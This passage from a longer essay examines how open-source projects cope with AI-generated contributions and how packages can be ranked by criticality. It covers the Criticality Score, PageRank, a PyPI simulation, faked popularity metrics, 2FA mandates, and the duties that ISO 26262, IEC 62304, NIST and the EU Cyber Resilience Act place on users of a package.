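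Since 13 February 2026, GitHub has let maintainers turn pull requests off or accept them only from collaborators, people who can already change the project's code (*New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* explains that contributions now take less effort to create but not to review. It also notes that maintainers dealt with waves of reports from automated scanners long before generative AI, and that restrictions can fall hardest on well-meaning newcomers.

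*Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) describes three later changes at GitHub. On 17 June, GitHub let maintainers cap how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once, and on 29 June it let them restrict issues to collaborators. On 28 October, it automatically exempted accounts from the cap once they reached a certain age or number of merged pull requests. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, told GitHub that the cap keeps outside contributions at a level the project can handle. GitHub chose which maintainers to quote, and it also sells Copilot, an agent that opens pull requests.

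ESLint, the code-checking tool whose component eslint-scope attackers compromised in 2018, began paying outside contributors in 2022. The payments reached $24,680 in 2025, and the project ended them on 13 November 2026. ESLint's *Retiring the contributor pool* (2026) says the team ended them because it had grown tired of working out which contributions were AI-generated, not because of the expense. The team had decided not to pay for AI-generated contributions and had asked people to disclose their use of AI, but not everyone did, and better models made AI-generated work harder to recognize. Other people then began accusing contributors of hiding AI use, in public comments and private messages. ESLint still takes AI-written pull requests for issues that its team has accepted, but its *AI policy* says it will close any others without review.

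Afroz and colleagues report that contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, must mark AI help with an "Assisted-by" tag, and that a person must sign off on the change and take legal responsibility for it. The kernel's developers also redirected duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports away from their private security list. The tag doesn't reduce the number of changes, but reviewers who see it know what kind of mistakes to expect. It also depends on contributors' honesty, which was the weak point at ESLint.

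Chiang cites a website that had listed the AI policies of 221 large or important projects by 20 November 2026. Only 24 of them ban AI-generated contributions, and most of the others set conditions such as disclosure or human review.

Afroz and colleagues drew up 11 response strategies from interviews with 11 maintainers, then asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely they were to adopt each one. The researchers also rated the effort each strategy would take.

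| Strategy | Effort | Likely to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter automated tests and scans | Low | 73% |
| Closing submissions with obvious warning signs unread | Low | 71% |
| Asking contributors to show that they understand the change | Medium | 67% |
| Requiring disclosure of AI use | Low | 63% |
| Asking about plans or permission before review | Medium | 62% |
| Fitting the AI policy to the project's purpose and risks | Medium | 60% |
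| Flagging risky submissions by signs such as account age | Medium | 58% |
| Using AI reviewers as a first filter | High | 48% |
| Judging the contributor's intent before the code | High | 43% |
| Requiring a verified identity or an endorsement | High | 39% |
| Rotating triage duties and inviting the community to review | High | 34% |

All four high-effort strategies fell below half. The only one that would bring in more human reviewers was the least popular, probably because most projects have no one to ask. Afroz and colleagues warn that the low-effort defences can harm a project in the long run. They protect maintainers now but turn away beginners who might have become maintainers later, and the project may look healthy for years before the shortage appears.

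### Why maintainers might earn less

Review also depends on people wanting to maintain packages. In *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) built an economic model of how that motivation changes when agents choose and use packages on people's behalf. They call this vibe coding, whether or not anyone reads the code.

1. A developer pays to write a program before she knows how good it will be.
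2. Once she knows, she shares it if the expected reward covers the cost of packaging, documenting and maintaining it.
3. Users choose among the shared packages and favour the better ones. Each user who deals with a package directly brings its developer some reward, such as reputation, a job offer or paid work.
4. A larger and better supply of packages makes the next program cheaper to write.

AI makes packages easier to use, which strengthens the last step. But a user whose agent reads the documentation never visits the project's website or asks its maintainer a question, so in the main version of the model the maintainer gets no reward from that user. If v is the share of use that goes through AI, the average reward per user falls to 1 − v times its former level.

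In the model, more projects are started and average quality rises as long as only developers use AI. The damage comes when users switch too. In the paper's main example, v is 70%. AI then lowers development costs by about 12%, which would offset an 11% fall in the reward, but the reward falls by 70%. With Koren and colleagues' preferred parameter values, their formulas give 70% fewer shared packages, 5% lower average quality, and users who are 36% worse off despite having better tools.

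Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for styling websites, shows how this might look in practice. Its creator said in January 2026 that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by nearly 80%, although more people than ever were using it. Tailwind relied on turning visitors into customers, so it was more exposed to a drop in visits than most projects.

The result reverses if maintainers get enough money from other sources. At v = 70%, developers would start as many projects as before if each AI-mediated user brought in at least 84% as much as a direct user, or if 84% of maintainers' income didn't depend on how people use the software. If half the income were independent of use, AI-mediated users would have to bring in 68% as much as direct ones. Koren and colleagues suggest grants, corporate sponsorship, and having AI companies share subscription revenue with maintainers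 according to which packages their agents load, much as Spotify pays musicians. In one small sponsorship, ESLint (2026) receives $1,000 a month from CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Over a year, that would be about 6% of the $204,452 that ESLint took in during 2025, when it spent $262,150.

Larger cost savings could also change the result. A 12% saving looks low for late 2026, given how quickly Blanchard rewrote chardet. In the model, the number of shared packages depends on the reward divided by the cost of sharing, so if AI reduced that cost by 70% as well, the number would not fall. But fewer developers would start projects, and under the model's formulas average quality would be about a third lower, which would be bad for dependents. So far, the number of new packages has grown quickly on several registries, so the predicted decline has not begun there.

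The model is less informative about packages like the duration parser. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that they treat packages as differing only in quality, while real infrastructure packages have many dependents and little direct visibility. The hospital's supplier reached the parser through other packages, so the parser's author never earned anything from the hospital and agents take little away from her. The model also covers whether people start and share packages, but not whether a package's only maintainer stops reading changes carefully, which is a more urgent worry when the package has many dependents.

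### Where AI helps maintainers

AI tools produce many false reports about curl, but they also help find real flaws in it. etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties* describes the vast majority of AI-generated reports to curl as nonsense, while an interview passage in *curl Removes Bug Bounties* says Stenberg knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections. Joshua Rogers, who is known for finding bugs with AI, supported ending the bounty payments. The quality of a report seems to depend largely on whether the person using the tool can check the finding before sending it.

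Automated tests can also do part of the checking. Pull requests haven't been a problem for curl, because nobody there spends time on one until it passes 200 automated jobs. Tests would miss the comma bug if none of them included a decimal comma, but they leave maintainers more time for faults that only a reader would notice.

AI reviewers could save more time. If one reliably dismissed six of the parser author's ten pull requests, she could again give half an hour to each of the other four. Maintainers are divided about relying on AI reviewers. One reason for caution is the evidence that models share mistakes. This is a better reason than the one a maintainer gave Afroz and colleagues, that "LLMs are very poor at detecting other LLMs", because a reviewer can spot a bug without knowing whether AI wrote the code.

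AI can also speed up a project's own work. On the day it ended its payments, ESLint (2026) released a version that is faster at working out which settings apply to each file. In benchmarks, it was more than three times as fast with Unix-style paths, but only about 15% faster with Windows paths. The improvements came mainly from AI-assisted work. ESLint had complained about the time it took to judge other submissions, but it evidently has no objection to good code from an AI.

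### Whether closing to strangers protects a package

Closing a project to outsiders blocks some attacks, such as the malicious submission in the UK AI Security Institute's test. Some attacks don't need a merge. Many projects run automated jobs whenever someone opens a pull request, and GitHub's pull_request_target setting gives those jobs access to the project's secrets. If a job also runs code from the pull request, that code can steal the secrets before anyone has read it. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced that public projects would have to allow the setting explicitly from that date. A project that accepts pull requests only from collaborators should be safe from strangers who try this attack.

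The attackers behind xz, event-stream and keyv all published through accounts that the projects trusted. Chiang argues that restricting outsiders reduces submissions without solving the problem of trust, and that projects mainly lack review capacity and control over permissions. GitHub's automatic exemptions are based on account age and merged pull requests, so Jia Tan, the account used in the xz attack, would have qualified easily.

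Letting only collaborators open issues and pull requests can even make a package less safe, because outsiders often notice what maintainers miss, as they did with event-stream, keyv and chardet. If those projects had been closed, the people who spotted the problems would have needed another way to reach someone who could act. A closed project also has fewer people to choose from when a tired maintainer wants help. ESLint says it met many future team members through its payments.

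Chiang would prefer that outsiders help with review by reading other people's changes, describing problems clearly and writing tests that reproduce them, and that projects count this as contribution. If a stranger sent the duration parser's author a one-line test with "1,5h" in it, it would take about a minute of her time, and the test would then check every later release, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

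## Ranking projects by importance

Useful outside help and money for maintainers are both scarce, so someone has to decide which packages get them first. The most direct way to fix risk tiering is to rank packages by their place in the dependency graph rather than by what their authors intended. Ranking by intention would put the duration parser last, because its author wrote it for her kitchen. Several groups already use similar rankings, but their formulas often pick different packages.

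### The Criticality Score

In 2020 Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, proposed a formula for ranking packages by importance. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, maintains a tool that applies it to projects on GitHub. OpenSSF's *criticality score* documents the tool and its settings. The formula is

Score = (1 / Σ αᵢ) · Σ αᵢ · log(1 + Sᵢ) / log(1 + max(Sᵢ, Tᵢ))

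Each Sᵢ is one of the tool's ten signals, a number such as the project's count of contributors. Tᵢ is the threshold at which the signal earns full credit, and αᵢ is its weight. Because of the logarithms, early growth earns most of the credit, so going from 10 to 100 contributors adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The score is the weighted average of the credit earned by each signal, and 1 is meant to be the maximum.

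| Signal | Weight | Threshold | Why it might indicate importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months since the project began | 1 | 120 | Older projects have had longer to gain users |
| Months since the last update | −1 | 120 | People rely less on projects that nobody maintains |
| Contributors | 2 | 5,000 | Many people find the project worth working on |
| Organisations they belong to | 1 | 10 | Several organisations depend on it |
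| Commits per week over a year | 1 | 1,000 | Busy projects matter slightly more, and changes can add flaws |
| Releases in a year | 0.5 | 26 | Users want new versions |
| Issues closed in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | Contributors respond to users |
| Issues updated in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | Contributors are active |
| Comments per issue in 90 days | 1 | 15 | Users are active |
| Mentions in commit messages | 2 | 500,000 | Other projects often name a dependency when they update it |

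Only the last signal estimates the number of dependents, and it uses a text search instead of a dependency graph. OpenSSF chose the text search because it also works for C and C++, which have no complete dependency graph. Eight of the other nine signals measure how many people work on a project and how active its contributors and users are.

Suppose the duration parser is now three years old and has 100,000 mentions, but its author is still the only contributor. With just the signals for age, contributors and mentions, the calculation is:

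- age: 1 × log(37) / log(121) = 0.753
- contributors: 2 × log(2) / log(5,001) = 0.163
- mentions: 2 × log(100,001) / log(500,001) = 1.755.

The total is 2.67, and dividing it by the combined weight of 5 gives a score of 0.53. A project of the same age with 100 contributors and 1,000 mentions would score 0.58. It would rank above the parser despite having a hundredth as many mentions, because the formula gives projects with fewer contributors a lower score. For someone deciding where to send help, having a single maintainer should raise a project's score.

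OpenSSF lets users change the weights, so a funder could give dependents more influence, but many people will see only the default. The Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index* uses the score to choose projects for its public statistics site and eventually aims to cover the top 10,000. Its worked example divides by 9.5, the total weight without the −1, and so gets 0.84 for a project that should score 0.94.

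### PageRank and key developers

Google's founders devised PageRank to rank web pages by the links between them. Applied to packages, it ranks each one by how often a walker would visit it if she started at a random package, repeatedly moved to one of the current package's dependencies, and occasionally jumped to a random package. The parser could rank highly even if only the calendar library listed it as a dependency, provided that enough other packages depended on the calendar library, directly or indirectly.

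In 2021, Pfeiffer's *Identifying Critical Projects via PageRank and Truck Factor* combined PageRank with an estimate of each project's truck factor, the number of people a project could lose before it was in danger. Pfeiffer credited each file to whoever had added the most lines to it, then counted how many of these owners it took to cover at least half the files.

| Package | Registry | PageRank | Truck factor | Criticality Score |
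|---|---|---|---|---|
| six | PyPI | 583 | 1 | 0.57 |
| numpy | PyPI | 288 | 6 | 0.86 |
| eslint | npm | 10,987 | 5 | 0.86 |
| mkdirp | npm | 7,084 | 1 | 0.29 |

PageRanks are comparable only within a registry. On PyPI, the package six, which helps the same code run on Python 2 and 3, had twice the PageRank of numpy, the main numerical library, but a much lower Criticality Score. Only 5,014 packages depended on six directly, but 22,628, about a tenth of PyPI, depended on it within three levels. The package idna, which handles internet addresses written in non-Latin alphabets, ranked fourteenth on PyPI by PageRank and had one key developer and a Criticality Score of 0.48.

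Across 92 projects, Pfeiffer found no correlation between PageRank and the Criticality Score (0.03). The Criticality Score tended to rise with the truck factor (0.54), so it was generally higher for projects that would cope better with losing a developer.

The truck factor can also be misleading. It is 1 for the requests library because one person wrote most of the early code, although a group now maintains the library. A funder using Pfeiffer's list would have to check whether each project that appears to depend on one developer actually does.

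Liu's *Combining dependencies with commit information* describes a way for Google's deps.dev team to add authorship to the graph. In one example, two projects, C and D, tie for first place on dependencies alone. Carol is the only author of D, while Alice and Bob together write C and the other two projects. Liu adds links in both directions between projects that share authors. These links let the walker leave C but not D, so D ranks first.

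This method could work badly when an author has several packages. If Carol also wrote an unrelated package, E, the links would let the walker move back and forth between D and E, and D would keep only half of Carol's visits. Yet D would be no safer, because a thief who took over Carol's account could publish both packages, as happened with Jared Wray's caching libraries.

### A simulation of all of PyPI

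In Tsakpinis and colleagues' model of PyPI, 730 packages account for most of the effect of better maintenance. The researchers used the model to test how well three support schemes choose packages.

The model starts with OpenSSF's "Maintained" score, which runs from 0 to 10. According to *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026), a project gets the highest score if it has had at least one commit a week for the past 90 days, and the lowest if its owner has archived it. Activity on issues earns partial credit. The simulation raises a package's score to 10 to find its improvement impact, and lowers it to 0 to find its regression impact. It multiplies each change in score by the number of packages that rely on the package, counting the package itself.

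If the parser scores 4 and has a reach of 2, its improvement impact is 6 × 3 = 18 and its regression impact is 4 × 3 = 12. Dividing each figure by the total for all 718,750 packages gives the parser's share.

| Selection | Packages | Share of improvement impact | Share of regression impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own choice | 730 | 80.0% | 82.2% |
| Highest PageRank | 730 | 69.7% | 84.6% |
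| Tidelift | 277 | 22.7% | 38.7% |
| Ecosyste.ms Python fund | 97 | 25.9% | 38.0% |
| GitHub Sponsors | 20,433 | 27.9% | 36.7% |

Tidelift pays maintainers out of its customers' subscriptions, and the table counts only the packages it fully supports. The Ecosyste.ms fund collects money for a whole language and divides it among the packages that are most critical according to its dependency data. GitHub Sponsors lets people donate to developers they choose, and the table includes every package whose owner had received at least one donation. The sponsored packages outnumbered the fund's by more than 200 to one but had about the same impact.

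Nesbitt, who runs Ecosyste.ms, calls the result external validation, though he acknowledges that he isn't a neutral reader. He didn't design the test or know about it in advance. He also ran his organisation's longer list of 523 critical Python packages through the same model, and they covered about 64% of improvement impact and 76% of regression impact.

The simulation gives good evidence that choosing by dependencies concentrates support on packages with many dependents, and that individual donors spread it more widely. But the fund and the model both count dependents, so their agreement doesn't independently show that failure of these packages would do the most harm. The fund's high impact per package is also partly due to its size, because when a selection starts with the largest packages, each further package adds less. A fairer test would compare the fund's selection with the model's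 own best 97 packages.

### Finished packages and busy ones

The simulation treats recent activity as good maintenance, which makes some of its results odd. According to Nesbitt, idna, colorama, six, python-dateutil, zipp and pyyaml top the improvement ranking because each has a Maintained score of 0 and between 90,000 and 200,000 dependents. He considers these packages finished rather than abandoned. If someone paid six's maintainer to make a commit every week, the model would show an enormous gain, but the only effect on six's dependents might be more updates to check.

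The regression figures have the opposite problem. A package that already scores 0 can't fall lower, so the model gives the package six no regression impact. That would be a poor guide for anyone protecting accounts, because an attacker who took over six could still try to reach every project that installs it.

AI agents make activity an even weaker sign that someone is looking after a project. Nesbitt warns that bots and scheduled agents can keep a project looking busy when no person is reading it. A package could earn a perfect Maintained score from weekly AI-written commits, even if its maintainer had stopped reviewing them.

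Tsakpinis and colleagues describe 0 and 10 as limits for comparing selections, not as forecasts of what support would achieve. They didn't measure whether money from any of the three schemes improved a package. They found practical obstacles to paying people. Of the 730 packages, 96.6% gave contact details but only 33.6% linked to a way to donate, and 311 appeared to have a single maintainer.

The state of a project's maintainers may matter more than small differences in its rank. Nesbitt examined critical packages in sixteen ecosystems and judged that about 12% of their repositories had lost their maintainers and another 20% would lose theirs if one tired person quit. He couldn't tell for a further 19% because nobody had recently tested whether anyone would respond. These are one observer's categories, but a funder could use them to decide whom to contact first.

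Two sensible rankings of the same graph can disagree. Of the model's 730 packages, 425 were also among the 730 with the highest PageRank. PageRank did slightly better on regression, and the model did clearly better on improvement. A funder therefore has to decide whether to prevent losses or pay for improvements before choosing a list.

### Private use

All these rankings use public data, so the hospital's program doesn't count towards any package's score. This does little harm if private users choose roughly the same packages as public ones. It matters more for a library that reads a hospital record format or a bank's payment files, because such a library might have a few hundred important users and hardly any public dependents.

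Organisations can correct some of this themselves. PyPI's *Gives criticality score for an open source project*, the documentation for an earlier version of OpenSSF's tool, suggests adding internal usage data to the calculation. The hospital's supplier could then rank packages by how many of its own products use them, but maintainers wouldn't learn the result unless the supplier told them.

Pfeiffer mentions a version of PageRank that favours packages chosen in advance. If hospital suppliers disclosed their direct dependencies to a health regulator, the regulator could start PageRank's random walk only from those packages. The resulting ranking would reflect inherited criticality for hospitals much more closely, and the regulator wouldn't have to publish which supplier used which package.

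### Faking importance

A ranking that brings rewards gives people a reason to manipulate it. *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues, 2025) breaks four widely used measures, including the Criticality Score, into their parts and estimates how hard each would be to fake. Maintainers can invent a commit history, because GitHub displays whatever dates they upload. They can also use scripts to open and close issues or to download a package repeatedly. Sellers offer GitHub stars for €0.08 each, or €0.80 for stars from accounts that GitHub is less likely to detect and remove.

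Dependents are also easy to fake, since anyone can publish empty packages that depend on the one they want to promote. Swierzy and colleagues found a large example on npm. A project called tea planned to reward developers according to a score similar to PageRank, and people responded by publishing thousands of automatically generated packages that depended on one another.

To estimate the number, the researchers looked for recent packages that had registered with tea, had few releases, and showed at least one other suspicious sign, such as depending almost entirely on packages created within four weeks of their own creation. They also counted everything that depended on these packages, which brought the total to 71,710, or 2% of the public registry. They checked a random 100 by hand, and all of them were fake.

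The fake packages made up 532 of the 1,000 npm packages with the most direct dependents, but none of the top 1,000 when the researchers also counted transitive dependents. This supports ranking packages by the whole dependency graph, though doing so may not protect a ranking for long. Because of how the researchers counted, no fake could have more than 71,709 dependents. A larger campaign could perhaps have reached the top 1,000 on the transitive measure too.

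Swierzy and colleagues recommend assessing important projects by hand where possible, checking how the numbers have changed over time, and being suspicious of a package with many dependents but few downloads. They also suggest counting references from packages already known to be genuine. The regulator's version of PageRank would have this protection built in, because a random walk starting from the hospital suppliers' dependencies would reach a fake package only if a real package depended on it or a random jump landed on it.

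An attacker who wants to avoid scrutiny has no reason to make a package look important. The owner of flatmap-stream, for example, would have preferred a low rank. Funders should worry most about faked importance, while people assigning reviews should also worry about dangerous packages that correctly rank low.

### Infrastructure with few dependents

Some software is critical even though few packages depend on it. Much of the internet would stop working without DNS servers, which translate names such as example.com into numerical addresses, and BGP software, which networks use to exchange routes for traffic. Other packages seldom list these as dependencies because they run as standalone programs. *An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software* uses them as an example of software that dependency counts and popularity can both miss.

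Most of a DNS server's criticality, C(v), comes from its own stakes, s(v), rather than from its dependents. A ranking that gives every package equal stakes leaves that part out. European law avoids the problem by listing DNS providers as potentially critical regardless of how many packages depend on their software.

Better dependency data solves only part of this. The *criticality score* page on pkg.go.dev documents a variant of OpenSSF's tool that counts dependents in Linux distributions such as Debian and covers projects hosted outside GitHub. In *Tracking Down Software Cluster Bombs*, Tatschner, Heinl and colleagues (2025) chose to analyse the Linux distribution NixOS, which has more than 80,000 packages and describes their dependencies precisely. Such data should pick up a C library such as xz, which a graph of one language's registry would miss, but a DNS server would still have few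 dependents.

Funders can use their own judgement instead. *An Overview of Cyber Security Funding* examined 68 grants, 44 from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency and 24 from OpenSSF. The German agency considers prevalence, relevance and the public interest, among other criteria, and has funded DNS and BGP projects. Network security was a main theme of eight of its grants and none of OpenSSF's, though the two organisations also have different purposes.

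Human judgement can also be disputed. The German agency gave a project €450,000 to improve a JavaScript library's documentation, and the study questions whether that library counts as foundational technology. Funders could start with a ranking, then ask specialists in networks, medicine and banking what is missing from it.

### How quickly rankings change

A one-time list of important projects will go out of date, but nobody seems to have measured how fast. In a 2022 bachelor's thesis, *Analyzing the Criticality of NPM Packages Through a Time-Dependent Dependency Graph*, Brands tried to build a graph of npm that records how dependencies change over time.

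The whole registry didn't fit into 500 gigabytes of memory, so the analysis covered only 100,000 packages, and its comparison of 2019 with 2021 was inconclusive. Researchers could do a better study by comparing the top 1,000 packages from one year to the next, using data from Nesbitt's organisation, which records the dependencies of every version of every package it has indexed.

The best-documented case is Moment.js, a JavaScript library for handling dates. Tatschner and colleagues describe earlier research in which its centrality, a measure of its importance in the dependency graph, began to fall in September 2018. Its developers declared it finished two years later, and its number of dependents started to drop only after that. A centrality measure can therefore give early warning of decline, but one case isn't enough to tell how reliable that warning is.

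Rising packages are the greater concern for AI-written code because so many new packages have appeared in 2026. The Criticality Score gives a two-month-old project less than a quarter of the possible credit for age, and OpenSSF's Maintained score isn't valid for projects younger than 90 days. Both choices are reasonable on average because most new packages never gain dependents, but a new package can become a dependency of a popular library within a week of release.

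### Stronger logins for the top packages

PyPI and npm have both used rankings to decide who must log in with two-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity.

| Date | Registry | Who had to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2022 | npm | Maintainers of the 100 packages with the most dependents |
| 31 May 2022 | npm | Maintainers of the top 500 |
| 1 November 2022 | npm | Maintainers of packages with over 1 million weekly downloads or over 500 dependents |
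| From July 2022 | PyPI | Maintainers of the top 1% of projects by downloads, in stages |
| 1 January 2024 | PyPI | Everyone who uploads or manages packages |

GitHub, which owns npm, gave all npm publishers some protection before it turned to the top packages. GitHub's *Enrolling all npm publishers in enhanced login verification* (2021) scheduled a basic extra login check for every publisher by 4 January 2022. The Record's *npm enrolls top 100 package maintainers into mandatory 2FA* explains that this check was a one-time code sent by email, and that npm planned from the start to eventually require full two-factor login for all users. GitHub's *High-impact package maintainers now require 2FA* (2022) announced that the schedule had reached its last ranked group.

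PyPI recalculated its list of critical projects every day from the previous six months of downloads. Once added, a project stayed on the list permanently, so packages that old systems might still install kept their protection. Vumetric's *PyPI mandates 2FA for critical projects, developer pushes back* (2022) gives the list's initial size as 3,818 projects and 8,218 accounts. Google paid for 4,000 security keys to help the maintainers comply with the 2FA requirement.

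Most developers reacted well, but Markus Unterwaditzer deleted his package atomicwrites after PyPI emailed to congratulate him on its critical status. Bitdefender's *PyPI repository enforces mandatory 2FA policy for critical Python projects* describes a developer, apparently Unterwaditzer, who deleted and republished a package to remove the label. PyPI's policy was meant to protect dependents, but the deletion it prompted briefly exposed them to the same kind of failure as left-pad. The incident also showed that a maintainer may see a high rank as unpaid work for other people's benefit.

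In May 2023, PyPI decided to extend the rule to every maintainer. PyPI administrator Donald Stufft agreed that an attacker can reach far more people through the most downloaded project than through the least downloaded (PyPI, 2023). But a single compromised package is enough to harm someone who installs it, and the attacker may then be able to take over other projects the victim maintains. The ChainDrop worm later spread this way. At first, PyPI exempted accounts with no projects, because compromising one would harm almost nobody but its owner.

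Extending the two-factor requirement to everyone had also become easier. Stufft writes that PyPI now had more confidence in its login system, funding for a security engineer, and a way for projects to publish automatically without a long-lived password or key. GitHub was introducing its own requirement, so many maintainers would need two-factor login anyway. Fiedler (2024) confirmed in *2FA Required for PyPI* that the rule had taken effect for everyone.

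PyPI expected its two-factor authentication requirement to greatly reduce account takeovers, but neither announcement includes the number before and after. The phishing attack on chalk and debug shows that an ordinary one-time code can still fail to stop a takeover. Even so, starting with the top packages gave PyPI time to learn how the requirement affected maintainers and its own volunteers before extending it.

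npm is moving towards broader rules too. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) introduces publishing keys that let an automated system submit a release but leave a maintainer to approve it with two-factor login. Using them is optional. But from January 2027, npm aims to stop all keys that bypass two-factor login from publishing directly, whatever the package's rank.

### Deciding where to stop

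A funder with a fixed budget only needs a ranking of packages, because it can fund them from the top down until the money runs out. In the PyPI simulation, the average package among the top 730 has about 3,900 times the improvement impact of the average package outside that group. Even if the model is wrong by a factor of a hundred, a funder who uses it should do much better than one who picks packages at random. Rankings can also help registries decide whose accounts to secure first, as in Zimmermann and colleagues' estimate for about 140 npm maintainers.

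A developer who wants to skip a review needs to know whether the package's inherited criticality is below the threshold at which a review is worthwhile. A ranking shows that one package probably matters more than another, but not how much harm either could do. The 718,020 packages outside the top group account for a fifth of the improvement impact, and the hospital's program could include any of them without changing that package's rank.

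How far down the ranking to extend protection also depends on how much money and effort it takes, which can change while the ranking stays the same. PyPI first required stronger logins from maintainers of the top 1% of projects, then from every maintainer, partly because these logins had become easier to provide. Cheap AI reviewers could similarly extend code review to lower-ranked packages. If they prove reliable, many packages that were sensible to leave unread in 2025 will be worth checking.

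## Setting requirements by use, or for everyone

Ranking packages requires predicting which ones will matter. One way to avoid that prediction is to put the duty on whoever builds a package into an important product, since they know what the product is for. Another is to give every package the same minimum protection, so that nobody has to decide whether the duration parser deserves it.

### How safety engineers pass criticality down

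Car makers have dealt with inherited criticality for years. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, starts from hazards such as unintended braking. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid the harm. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest, or no level if ordinary quality control is enough. Each safety requirement takes the level of the hazard it is meant to prevent, and so does the software that implements it.

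Less important software in the same component also takes on the highest level unless engineers demonstrate freedom from interference, which means that no failure in the less important software could spread and breach a safety requirement. Failing software might use too much processor time, overwrite another program's memory, or pass on wrong or late data.

This is close to the simpler alternative to C(v), which gives each package the highest stakes among its dependents. The engineers treat p as 1 until they have shown that it is 0, instead of estimating it.

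Suppose the hospital's supplier follows the same logic. If its program uses the parser to decide when a patient's next check is due, a wrong answer is the hazard, and isolating the parser would not justify a lower level. If the program uses the parser only to print how long a report took to prepare, the supplier could run the parser in a separate process with limited time and memory and treat it as unimportant. The same forty lines can therefore need strict treatment in one program and hardly any in another, so a single rank for the package can't fit both.

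ISO 26262 also lets engineers split a requirement between two independent components and develop each to a lower level. The supplier could add a second duration parser to check the first. But if the same AI model wrote both parsers, they might both delete commas. The standard requires engineers to look for common causes of failure like this before they rely on the split.

Some components are built before anyone knows where they will be used. Under ISO 26262, the developer of such a component writes down the use she assumes, and whoever adopts it has to confirm that the assumptions hold. The parser's author could do a small version of this in a minute by stating in her README that durations must use decimal points, but only if she had thought of decimal commas.

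### Software of unknown provenance

IEC 62304, the corresponding standard for medical software, sorts programs into class A if they can't injure anyone, B if they could cause a minor injury and C if they could cause death or serious injury. Each part inherits the class of the whole unless the manufacturer documents a reason for a different one. The standard calls a package like the parser "software of unknown provenance", meaning that its developers didn't write it for use in a medical device or that adequate records of its development don't exist. The term doesn't refer to signed build records.

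For such a package in a class C program, the manufacturer has to:

- record its name, its maker and the exact version
- state what the program needs from it, and what it needs in order to run
- consider how its failure could contribute to a hazard
- check any published list of its known faults
- have a procedure for assessing updates.

None of these steps requires anyone to read the code. The list of known faults wouldn't help with the comma bug, because nobody has reported it. Writing down what the program needs would be more likely to catch it. A supplier that wrote "accepts durations as nurses in Munich type them" would have to test that, and the test would probably include a decimal comma.

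*Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) reports that the median GitHub project in its sample had 11 direct and 150 transitive dependencies in production. At two hours each, the paperwork for a program with that many dependencies would take about 320 hours, and every other supplier would have to repeat most of it.

The standard also may not apply, because software that only books appointments usually isn't a medical device, but software that works out when a patient needs monitoring may be.

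### Where the law draws the line

In the United States, a 2021 presidential order on cybersecurity required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to define critical software for federal agencies. Under NIST's definition, which is based on function, software is critical if it contains, or directly depends on, a component with at least one listed attribute, such as running with elevated privileges or controlling access to data.

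Under this rule, criticality passes from a component to the software that uses it, in the opposite direction from inherited criticality. A program that directly depends on a privileged networking library counts as critical because of that library. A hospital's reliance on the duration parser doesn't make the parser critical, because it has none of the attributes and no dependencies that could have them. Use still matters because NIST limits the definition to software bought for or running in production systems, so a prototype can become critical when somebody deploys it.

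The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to making the user of a package responsible. *The Cyber Resilience Act*, as published on cyberresilienceact.eu, requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence over third-party components, including free open-source ones, so that these don't compromise the product's security. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must tell the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written. These duties would return some of the benefit to maintainers who now get nothing from their dependents.

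The parser's author has no obligations under the act. The European Commission explains that the act covers open-source software only when somebody supplies it commercially, and Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) adds that a donation link alone doesn't make a project commercial. The act also creates a role for "stewards", organisations such as foundations that provide sustained support for open-source projects meant for commercial use. They have lighter duties than manufacturers and face no fines. Manufacturers can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

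Few of these duties apply yet.

| In force from | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers | Report severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours |
| 11 December 2027 | Manufacturers | Assess risks, exercise due diligence over components, fix vulnerabilities and normally support the product for at least five years |
| 11 December 2027 | Stewards | Have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report to the extent that they are involved in development |

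The *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, confirm that stewards don't have to report before December 2027. So in December 2026 the hospital's supplier may have to report an attack that came through the parser, but the act doesn't yet require the supplier to examine the parser beforehand.

The act will have gaps even after 2027. Products sold before the deadline have to meet the full requirements only if their makers substantially modify them afterwards. The act excludes medical devices, which have their own regulation, and Orrick notes that software running remotely for its users regularly falls outside it too. Manufacturers must draw up a bill of materials, which lists a product's components, but it has to cover only top-level dependencies, and the parser is three levels down. The comma bug counts as a vulnerability under the act only if an attacker could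 exploit it, so a missed check in Munich could be a serious safety failure without being a cybersecurity failure.

It is also unclear how much diligence will be enough. The Commission's July 2026 guidance isn't binding, and according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), there was not yet a harmonised standard that manufacturers could follow to be presumed compliant. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the act. Most packages can't rely on a steward to make up for this, because most open-source projects don't have one, as heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* reports from a working group. Nesbitt complains that the act created the steward role but left maintenance unfunded.

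One little-noticed provision could help with the problem of private dependents. It lets authorities ask manufacturers of a type of product for their bills of materials and combine them, anonymised, into an assessment of what the EU depends on. If they did this for hospital software and asked for full lists, they could find packages like the parser without revealing which supplier uses them.

### What happens when projects fix their versions

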